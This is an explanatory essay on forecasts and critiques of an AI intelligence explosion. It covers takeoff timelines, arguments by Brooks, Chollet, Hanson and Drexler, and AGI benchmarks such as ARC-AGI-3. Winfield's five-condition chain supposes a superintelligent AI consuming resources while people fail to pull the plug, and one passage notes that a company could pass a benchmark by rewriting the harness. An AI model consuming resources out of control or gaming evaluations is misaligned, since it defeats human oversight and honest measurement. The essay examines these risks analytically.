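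### One better researcher or 100,000 slightly worse ones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that top AI researchers have about four times as much "research taste" as the median researcher. Research taste is roughly the skill of choosing experiments worth running. To separate the quality of researchers from their number, suppose, then, that the best researcher is worth four median ones, and that a company employs 2,000 people, each worth one median researcher on average.

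The company can choose between two AI systems. The first has passed the crossover because it is somewhat better than the best researcher. It is worth five median researchers, but it costs so much that the company can run only one copy, which raises the workforce from 2,000 to 2,005, a gain of 0.25 per cent. The second is somewhat worse than the best researcher, so it has not passed the crossover. It is worth three median researchers, and the company can afford to run 100,000 copies, which raise the workforce to 302,000, or 151 times its original size.

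Research output would rise by much less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose, for illustration, that the duplication were so severe that output grew only with the square root of the workforce. The 100,000 copies would still make the company about 12 times as productive, while the single better system would raise its output by about 0.1 per cent.

Shared blind spots could do more damage, because every copy of a network contains the same numbers and is therefore likely to make similar mistakes. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the system always solves one problem in 100 and always fails at the other 99, 100 copies solve no more problems than one copy does. Developers could train several different systems or give the copies different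 instructions, but this would help only to the extent that the systems then failed on different problems.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some problems must be solved in sequence. If each of ten experiments depends on the result of the one before and takes a week to run, the series takes ten weeks, however many copies of the AI are available. The researchers also warn that economists have tested the standard formulas for research output only against growth of a few per cent a year, so the formulas may not hold for a workforce that suddenly becomes a hundred times larger.

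The copies would need chips for their experiments too. If 100,000 of them had to share the chips that 2,000 people used before, each would get a fiftieth as much. Choosing experiments well would then matter more, and a single outstanding system could contribute far more than one extra researcher usually does. Suppose the best human researcher used to choose all the company's experiments, and one copy of the better system takes over and chooses experiments that yield 25 per cent more progress. A year's progress would then take the company a little under ten months, which is a remarkable gain from a single researcher but far from an explosion.

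### Milestones in place of a crossing

Forecasters who expect this sort of acceleration usually predict several milestones. The AI Futures Project's first is the *automated coder*, which the leading AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This definition takes account of cost and the number of copies as well as skill, so a company could reach the milestone without any one system being better than its best engineer at everything.

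An automated researcher would also do the rest of the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. The AI Futures Project also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which would be much better than those experts.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland brought his forecast forward by a similar amount. In August the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, a third member, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He considered the figures from the group's model, about 70 and 90 per cent, overconfident.

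The group's preferred method starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up. The simplest version assumes that the excess above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

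Present uplift is uncertain, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. The excess would then have to rise from 0.04 to 19, but because growth is exponential, this takes only about 44 months and moves the date to the spring of 2030. The larger risk is that the doubling slows down, which Halstead suggests could happen if AI systems' reliability and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill.

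The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from AI systems' *time horizons*. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured answers it already believed.

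The group's fourth check uses *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. The group estimates that real progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, depending on the measure. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so a government that deliberately slowed it down would not prove them wrong.

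On automated research, Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to carry out projects lasting months by mid-2028. These assume that time horizons continue to double about every three months, as they have since 2024. Between 2019 and 2024 they doubled about every seven months, and at that pace the date would be considerably later. Research also requires deciding which projects are worth doing, which is a separate skill from completing them. Halstead mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks whose results testers could verify. If that holds more widely, the automated researcher may arrive soon after the automated coder.

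Forecasts for the later stages vary more. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time that training runs take, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead then adjusted the interval between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He gave equal weight to maximum lengths of two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and a 25 per cent probability to a minimum of six months, in case some steps in research cannot be hurried. These adjustments allow an interval of a few months or of more than a decade.

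Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, had earlier made a narrower forecast about the whole economy, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. On that schedule, AI would pass through every intermediate stage, as Christiano expects, and would do so in about four years.

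## The view that capability has to be designed and does not arrive by itself

Good, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about when AI progress would speed up, but all three expect capable machines to help produce more capable ones. Other writers think this is wrong about how technology improves. They argue that machines get the abilities people work to give them, and that this work is slow, involves many people and depends as much on tools and institutions as on cleverness. Few of these critics think human-level AI is impossible. If sound, some of their arguments would rule out any intelligence explosion, while others would rule out only a sudden one, or only one in which a single machine improves itself.

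### Skill at one task does not spread to others

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a founder of iRobot, set out the best-known version of this view in a blog post, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017). MIT Technology Review published a shorter version a month later as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Brooks thinks human-level AI is possible in principle, but he believes it is much further off than most forecasters do, and that people may not be clever enough to build it.

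One of the seven errors is to infer general competence from a single performance. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could only produce the label. Brooks made a similar point about learning. A person who knows chess can cope with a small change in the rules, but the programs that beat champions at chess and Go could not, and engineers had to write special code and prepare special data for each new domain.

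That was a fair description of AI in 2017, but a single language model that accepts pictures can now label the photograph, answer the questions about Frisbees and write a program that simulates one in flight. Brooks was right that nobody should infer general ability from one skill. But developers have since found a method that produces many skills at once, so not every domain needs its own purpose-built system anymore.

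A more philosophical argument concerns a machine's desires. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person at all three. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that such a program could not turn itself into a general agent, meaning one that acts in many different contexts. In their view, a machine can form new beliefs by learning, but it can get new desires only from desires it already has or from something outside it, such as a programmer, so a program that desires only to win at Go has no reason to do anything outside the game.

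This is a good argument against a game-playing program becoming a general intelligence by itself. It works less well for a language model, because developers deliberately train it to follow whatever instructions users give, so it can be useful in many contexts without wide-ranging desires of its own. Whether training also produces abilities that nobody planned is a separate, empirical question. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require a general agent, since in Chalmers's version a machine good only at programming could in principle start one.

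### Slow arrival and slow deployment

Brooks describes the Singularity as the idea that an AI with its own goals becomes better than people at AI research, then improves rapidly on its own as computers get endlessly faster. In 2017 he considered this remote because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so that obstacle is gone.

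His objection to endless growth has held up better. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes of music in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Brooks used to extrapolate this trend for his laboratory's sponsors, and it implied 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped soon after the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection, and Brooks concluded that exponential trends end when they reach a physical limit or when nobody has a reason to pay for more. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* applies similar caution to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and argues that steady improvement in chips would not by itself turn it into human-level intelligence.

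Neither argument rules out an explosion. The iPod trend ended because demand ran out, but an AI company would keep paying for faster research long after a music lover had stopped paying for more storage. A physical limit would eventually stop an explosion, but perhaps only after a great deal of growth. Even if the claim about chips is correct, people or machines could still make progress by finding better methods.

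Brooks's firmest claim is that "We will not suddenly be surprised by the existence of such super-intelligences", because less capable machines will come first and people will adjust both the machines and the world as they go. He expects belligerent machines before any evil superintelligence, and grumpy and annoying ones before those. This is close to Christiano's view. On this view, superintelligence would not arrive without warning, but there is no limit on how fast the later stages could follow one another. Davidson's four-year forecast is consistent with this.

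Brooks also thinks people overestimate how fast new technology spreads. The controllers that run most factories imitate electrical relays from before 1968, and one large manufacturer told him it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. The United States Air Force expects to fly B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040. These examples are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would quickly transform factories, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI research would accelerate. Brooks contrasts hardware with online software, which companies can update almost hourly at almost no cost. AI research mostly changes software, so his contrast supports the view that it could move faster than the rest of the economy.

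### Winfield's five conditions

Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, argued that the feared disaster would require too many things to happen in a row. Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster*, made the case for readers of the Guardian, and the science writer Michael Shermer later repeated it: Shermer (2017) quotes the whole chain. There would be a problem if

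1. people succeed in building human-equivalent AI,
2. that AI acquires a full understanding of how it works,
3. it succeeds in improving itself and produces a super-intelligent AI,
4. the super-intelligent AI, by accident or from malice, starts to consume resources, and
5. people fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concludes that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". Only the first three conditions concern an intelligence explosion. The other two concern whether it would end badly, so a reader could agree that disaster is improbable and still expect the explosion.

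He gave no probabilities, and the conclusion depends heavily on them, because a long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have come true, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent and the chance of the first three is 12.5 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the figures are 33 and 51 per cent.

The second condition may also be unnecessary. Developers improve neural networks today without fully understanding how they work, by changing something and testing whether the result is better, and an AI system could do the same. The third condition assumes that one machine improves itself. If many systems improved one another, or built their successors from scratch, an explosion could happen without meeting all of Winfield's conditions. His chain of conditions gives the probability of only one route to an explosion,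 and the total probability has to include any others.

A few weeks later, Winfield (2014) made a different complaint in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*. He asks the reader to imagine that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within 100 years, and then to hear about all the nightmares its misuse could cause. In his example, the reader soon wants to stop the research and has forgotten about climate change. Winfield calls this the fallacy of privileging the hypothesis, which means giving one possibility far more attention than the evidence for it deserves.

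The comparison with faster-than-light spacecraft was fairer in 2014 than it is now. Nobody is building such a spacecraft, and known physics gives strong reasons to think nobody can. AI companies are openly trying to automate their own research and have already automated parts of it. That is enough evidence to make an intelligence explosion worth studying, though it doesn't show that one will follow.

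### A mind depends on its surroundings

In November 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the critique that comes closest to rejecting the whole idea. He argued that the idea's supporters misunderstand both intelligence and self-improving systems. His own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He describes a brain as one part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation, and people's surroundings currently limit them more than their brains do.

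If that is right, a better brain in the same surroundings will not achieve much more. Chollet supported this by noting that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, and that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own. This strengthens the objection that Good's machine would have to outdo a whole community of designers.

The failure of individual humans to design a mind greater than their own does not show that civilisation cannot do so. No individual has designed an airliner alone either, yet companies build them. On Chollet's own account, civilisation is the designer that matters, and it may be able to build minds greater than any of its members'. If it did, those minds would become part of it and contribute to its next efforts, and Chollet would need a further reason to think that their contribution would stay small.

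His point about surroundings also applies more to some tasks than to others. A robot that has to learn carpentry needs wood, tools and time. An AI system doing software research works in surroundings made of code, documents and computers, where it can run many of its experiments. A language model also absorbs a large part of civilisation's knowledge in training, because people have written so much of it down. It doesn't absorb the unrecorded habits and techniques that laboratories also rely on, but it starts with much more knowledge than an isolated brain would.

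In *François Chollet*, a clip from the AI Podcast, Chollet said that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. He said it is typically not explosive because "no system exists in isolation", and improving one part makes another the bottleneck. In AI research, for instance, waiting for experiments could limit progress once machines did the thinking.

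The bottleneck argument would rule out an explosion if every round of improvement ran into a bottleneck that AI could not fix in time. Chollet expects this because other self-improving systems, including science, behave that way. But the argument depends on how large the bottlenecks are, and he didn't measure them in AI research. If AI could also shorten the delays they cause, by designing smaller experiments or predicting their results, progress could keep accelerating for several more rounds.

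Yudkowsky replied within days in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as an almost supernatural power over one's surroundings. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the point of view of 1517. The second example supports Chollet's case at least as much as Yudkowsky's, because human brains hardly changed in those 500 years. The difference came from accumulated knowledge and equipment.

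Yudkowsky also noted that Go programs had recently improved a lot in a short time without anything he would call a seed AI. Recursive self-improvement is only one way for capability to rise, so a successful argument against it would not show that progress has to be slow.

### Communities make the advances

In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (*Foresight*, 2018), Jebari and Lundborg distinguish *intelligence*, an individual's cognitive capacity, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, although human intelligence has changed little. Techne also varies more from person to person, and they infer that machines would take a long time to overtake it. They conclude that human organisations could keep control of AI.

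Suppose the most intelligent person scores 1.5 times as high as the least intelligent on some scale, but the best-equipped person can do 1,000 times as much as the worst-equipped. A machine whose ability doubles every year would pass through the human range of intelligence in about seven months, but would take about ten years to pass through the range of techne because that range is wider. If its ability doubled every month, that would take only about ten months, so a wide range makes a sudden overtaking less likely but doesn't exclude an explosion.

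The economist Robin Hanson had defended a related view against Yudkowsky in 2008, in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project might find a few deep insights into how minds work and outpace the rest of the world. Hanson thought progress consists mostly of small innovations, which many people find and which soon spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs. In his view, a team with one new idea would still depend on everyone else for thousands of others, so it would do better to trade with the world than to try to outgrow it alone.

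Suppose one company makes 5 per cent of the useful discoveries in its field. If it doubles its output and everyone else carries on as before, the field advances 5 per cent faster. If its discoveries reach competitors after six months, they never put it more than about six months ahead. To get further ahead, it would have to produce more than all the others together, or keep its discoveries secret.

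Hanson's argument allows for rapid growth. Afflictor's *Rodney Brooks* page, which collects extracts about robots and AI, reports Hanson's forecast of an economy that might double every month. At that rate, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, far more than Christiano's test requires. Hanson rejects the idea that one machine or one small team would achieve this alone, and expects any acceleration to include much of the economy.

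The usual reply to both arguments is that a developer could create a community by running thousands of copies of one system. This weakens any argument based on the limits of a single mind. Hanson's point about shared progress still holds if several companies can run similar numbers of copies, but not if one company gets far more chips or much better software than the rest.

### Drexler's services

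Eric Drexler agreed with the other critics that a self-improving machine is the wrong way to picture AI progress, but he still expected that progress to accelerate. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the fact that AI systems come from research and development. That work consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of these tasks requires a machine that can do everything.

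He argues that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, so that each advance speeds up the work that leads to the next. The argument is hard to dispute if AI can learn to do any human task, but Brooks and Chollet would not readily grant that assumption.

Drexler calls the result *comprehensive AI services*. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. One of these services is developing new services. Drexler summarized the idea in his slides for a January 2019 conference, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, as "Automated service development is general intelligence". The generality belongs to the collection of systems and the people who direct them, so no single system needs to be general.

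A translation service, for example, might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it would take in text and put out text, and its task would not require it to redesign itself. A separate development system would collect experience from many users, train a better version and test it before release. The translator would improve from one version to the next, as commercial software does now, without modifying itself. Drexler argues that combining these functions in one autonomous machine would make it harder to build and less safe, with no benefit.

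In this arrangement, people would decide what the services are for and, for some time, also supply the deeper ideas. By 2017, programs had found better network designs and training procedures, but only by searching among options that researchers had laid out. Drexler expected human insight to remain necessary for defining such searches "for some time to come", while automation sped up the testing of each idea. He thought basic research could eventually run very fast with little human guidance, as long as people supervised how the results were applied.

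Of the arguments here, Drexler's rules out the least. He titled one chapter "R&D automation provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion", and wrote that the pace of development would have "no obvious limits". He denies that an explosion needs a single agent that rewrites itself, and cites Chollet's essay as an example of the complacency that comes from assuming it does. If he is right, showing that no machine can bootstrap itself to superintelligence is only weak evidence against an explosion.

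In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), he reviewed his own forecast and found it partly wrong. He had imagined many specialised systems, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that combining so many functions in one system would be too complicated, and he conceded that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that somebody would probably build them. But the most striking uses of AI in AI development fitted his model. Developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models, and no system had to modify itself.

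### Design by people and design by machines

The claim that capability requires design can mean that better AI systems don't appear unless somebody or something works out how to build them, or that a human has to work this out. The critics do not always separate these two meanings.

The first meaning is very plausible, but it doesn't contradict Good's argument, in which an ultraintelligent machine sets off the explosion by designing better machines. Even if every improvement took deliberate work, an intelligence explosion could still happen as long as machines did the work quickly enough. Only the second meaning, if true, would prevent one, because progress would then depend on how fast people could come up with ideas.

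Brooks's remarks about preparation by human engineers described what machine learning needed in 2017, which doesn't show that later methods will need the same. Jebari and Lundborg's argument about desires requires an outside influence, but that influence could come from another machine as easily as from a programmer. Drexler says outright that the need for human insight will shrink.

Design also has several parts: deciding what is worth building, thinking of an approach, writing the code, running the experiments and judging the results. Machines could take over most of these, and people might not slow progress much if they only chose the goals. They would slow it a great deal if they had to supply every new approach, because machines could then only refine human ideas, and the refinements would run out until the next idea came. The strongest form of the critics' case is therefore a testable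 prediction that machines will remain poor at finding new approaches.

### Brooks's later forecasts

Drexler had revised his account by 2023, but Brooks has kept to his. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has checked every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judges that they held up pretty well and that overall he was "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning no earlier than 2023. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be.

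A year earlier he had said just as definitely that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job, nor of "replacing scientists with AI programs" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In March 2025 he added predictions for the following ten years. One was that language models need a great deal of machinery around them to keep them within bounds, and that developers have yet to invent most of it.

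In the summer of 2026 Brooks tidied up the list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and left his long-range AI forecasts unchanged. He still expects no AI system with an ongoing existence like a mouse's before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. He thinks a robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does will not come before 2050. These forecasts all concern machines that operate in the world over time, the kind of AI Brooks has always wanted to build, so AI research done entirely on computers could speed up tenfold without proving any of them wrong.

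## Is there a single point at which a machine overtakes a person?

Brooks compares machines with a mouse, a dog and a six-year-old child, and expects them to fall short for years. A mathematician in November 2026 could point out that an AI system had just helped to prove a theorem that people had failed to prove since 1859. Both comparisons are fair, but they lead to opposite answers about whether a machine has overtaken a person. The answer depends on how one weighs what machines do well against what they do badly.

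### How the weights decide

People and machines have many separate abilities, each at its own level. A machine surpasses a person without qualification only if it is better at all of them. Otherwise, whether it surpasses the person depends on how much each ability counts.

Suppose there are only two abilities, solving mathematical problems and remembering what happened last week, each scored out of 100. A person scores 50 in mathematics and 80 in memory, and a machine scores 90 and 40.

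| Weight on mathematics | Weight on memory | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 62 | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 65 |
| 40% | 60% | 68 | 60 |

The machine is ahead in the first row and behind in the last, although neither the person nor the machine has changed.

The date of the crossover also depends on the weights. Suppose the machine's memory improves by ten points a year while its mathematics stays at 90. If mathematics gets 60 per cent of the weight, the machine overtook the person two years ago. If it gets 40 per cent, the machine will overtake the person in 16 months, and if it gets 20 per cent, in three years. Some choices of weights will still put the person ahead until the machine's memory matches the person's in four years, so the possible dates span at least six years.

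Agreeing on weights wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the marks depend on the questions. If examiners rewrote the memory test so that the same two scored 70 and 50, the effect would be much like giving memory less weight.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarize a person's general intelligence in a single figure and lose less information than one might expect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Machines' scores on different tests need not follow the same pattern, and so far they haven't.

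### A test battery made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together.

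| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total combines very uneven scores. It earned 90 per cent on the first four abilities but only 27 per cent on the three kinds of memory. It scored zero on storing long-term memories, which the test checks by asking it, for example, to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires parity across the whole profile, so the systems tested in 2025 do not pass.

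Developers work around the missing memory by giving a model a long written record of what has happened so far to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But people keep diaries and look things up, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. If what matters is what a system can achieve, as Legg and Hutter held, then the workaround ought to count when it succeeds, though it would still be a poor substitute for memory on the longest tasks.

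Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are only one possible choice for calculating their total. They also warn that a machine with 90 per cent overall and nothing for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. A person would have to master every ability tested to get full marks, which is more than a university degree requires. Many graduates would presumably fall short, so a machine could overtake most educated adults while scoring well below 100.

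### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has a narrower measure of how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported that humans could solve 100 per cent of the games, while the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent.

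Those two figures measure different things. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that ten members of the public tried each game, and that a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The human score of 100 per cent therefore results from this selection rule. It shows that at least two people solved each game, but not whether any one person could have solved them all. Games that too few people could finish went back to their designers, so the benchmark also favours puzzles that suit human minds.

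The AI score measures efficiency. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

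The "human" in this comparison is thus a composite of whichever players succeeded at each level. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but the crossover concerns one machine and one human. To detect it, the foundation would have to test individual people on the whole set and compare the AI with each of them.

### One network, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one set of software around it and 99.9 per cent with another.

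A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes the model each new picture of the game, sends back the model's action and determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories so that they still fit.

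The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored above 96 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". When both harnesses led to a solution, runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

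An earlier experiment gave an even more extreme result. In one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers at Duke University had built. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that specially engineered harnesses transfer poorly to new tasks, and as a reason to keep them out of the official scores. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because it uses general features that OpenAI offers for any long task.

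The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models with one another. It seems harsh as a comparison with humans, because the people who played the games didn't lose their train of thought after every move. However, they had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep written notes under either harness.

Whether a machine has overtaken a person can depend on its harness, the software around the trained network. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity in action efficiency. On the Standard harness, the same network fell well short. "The machine" therefore has to include the harness as well as the network. A company could pass a human benchmark by rewriting the harness, without training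 anything new.

On this test, Astra overtook people in skill before it could compete with them on price. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game before bonuses, while Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set.

### A scale with no human on it

Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks AI models against one another and leaves people out. Its problem is that different models have taken different benchmarks, so their averages aren't comparable. Epoch solves this much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark together, choosing values that best fit all the known results. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

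score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 0.1 and the model is 20 points above the benchmark, it should score about 88 per cent. The size of a point is a convention, which Epoch fixes by giving set values to two AI models.

A single number summarizes an AI model's abilities reasonably well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found many AI abilities rise together as training compute increases.

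People would be hard to place on the same scale. In early 2026 the leading models could answer far more factual questions than almost any individual, yet they scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people could finish in minutes. A typical person would therefore rank near the bottom of the index on factual knowledge but above every model on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch could average the two, but the human line's position would then depend on which benchmarks it included. The index can therefore track progress among machines, but it can't give a date on which they pass people.

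### Claims that AGI has arrived

When Astra came out, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called it AGI. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that he also said AGI had already been achieved in March, when the best models scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train these systems, so he isn't a neutral judge. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes a more limited claim, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

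ARC Prize, which awarded that score, declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect result would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life has neither. ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It did call Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

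The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also disputed that Astra was AGI. He and 32 others wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Under its definition, a machine that stores no long-term memories could not be AGI, however well it did at everything else.

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results, because the two sides disagree about which weaknesses a system can have and still count as a general intelligence. The denials have a clearer basis, since both ARC Prize and Hendrycks and colleagues published their standards in advance. Huang's two dates are hard to assess without a stated standard.

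### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at complex numbers with real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open question in their subject.

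Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct (Mathlib is a public library of mathematics written in Lean). They had confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
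- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had found.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that some further checks were still running on 22 November and the completed ones had found no errors. The library also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for related functions named after Dirichlet.

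That is unusually strong evidence that the proof is right, but few people could say why it works. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard thinks no human yet fully understands it. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

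The other results of that autumn were less well established. Gulf News, in *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, reported that OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid motion appeared correct, although mathematicians had yet to vet it fully. Bauschard's newsletter essay *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) lists several more. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation within five hours of each other. Google posted six papers by a team of AI agents, none of which an outside expert had checked by 28 November. An OpenAI result from October has more support, because independent mathematicians wrote it up and extended it. It sets a new limit on how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers must grow with their size. Neural networks do such multiplications constantly,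 but theoretical improvements of this kind rarely make them faster in practice.

Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him and that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved. But he also steered the project towards a promising approach and worked on it for about six weeks, so the achievement belongs to him and Claude together. According to Gulf News, Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann Hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof, though he had read only Alpöge's brief remarks at the time.

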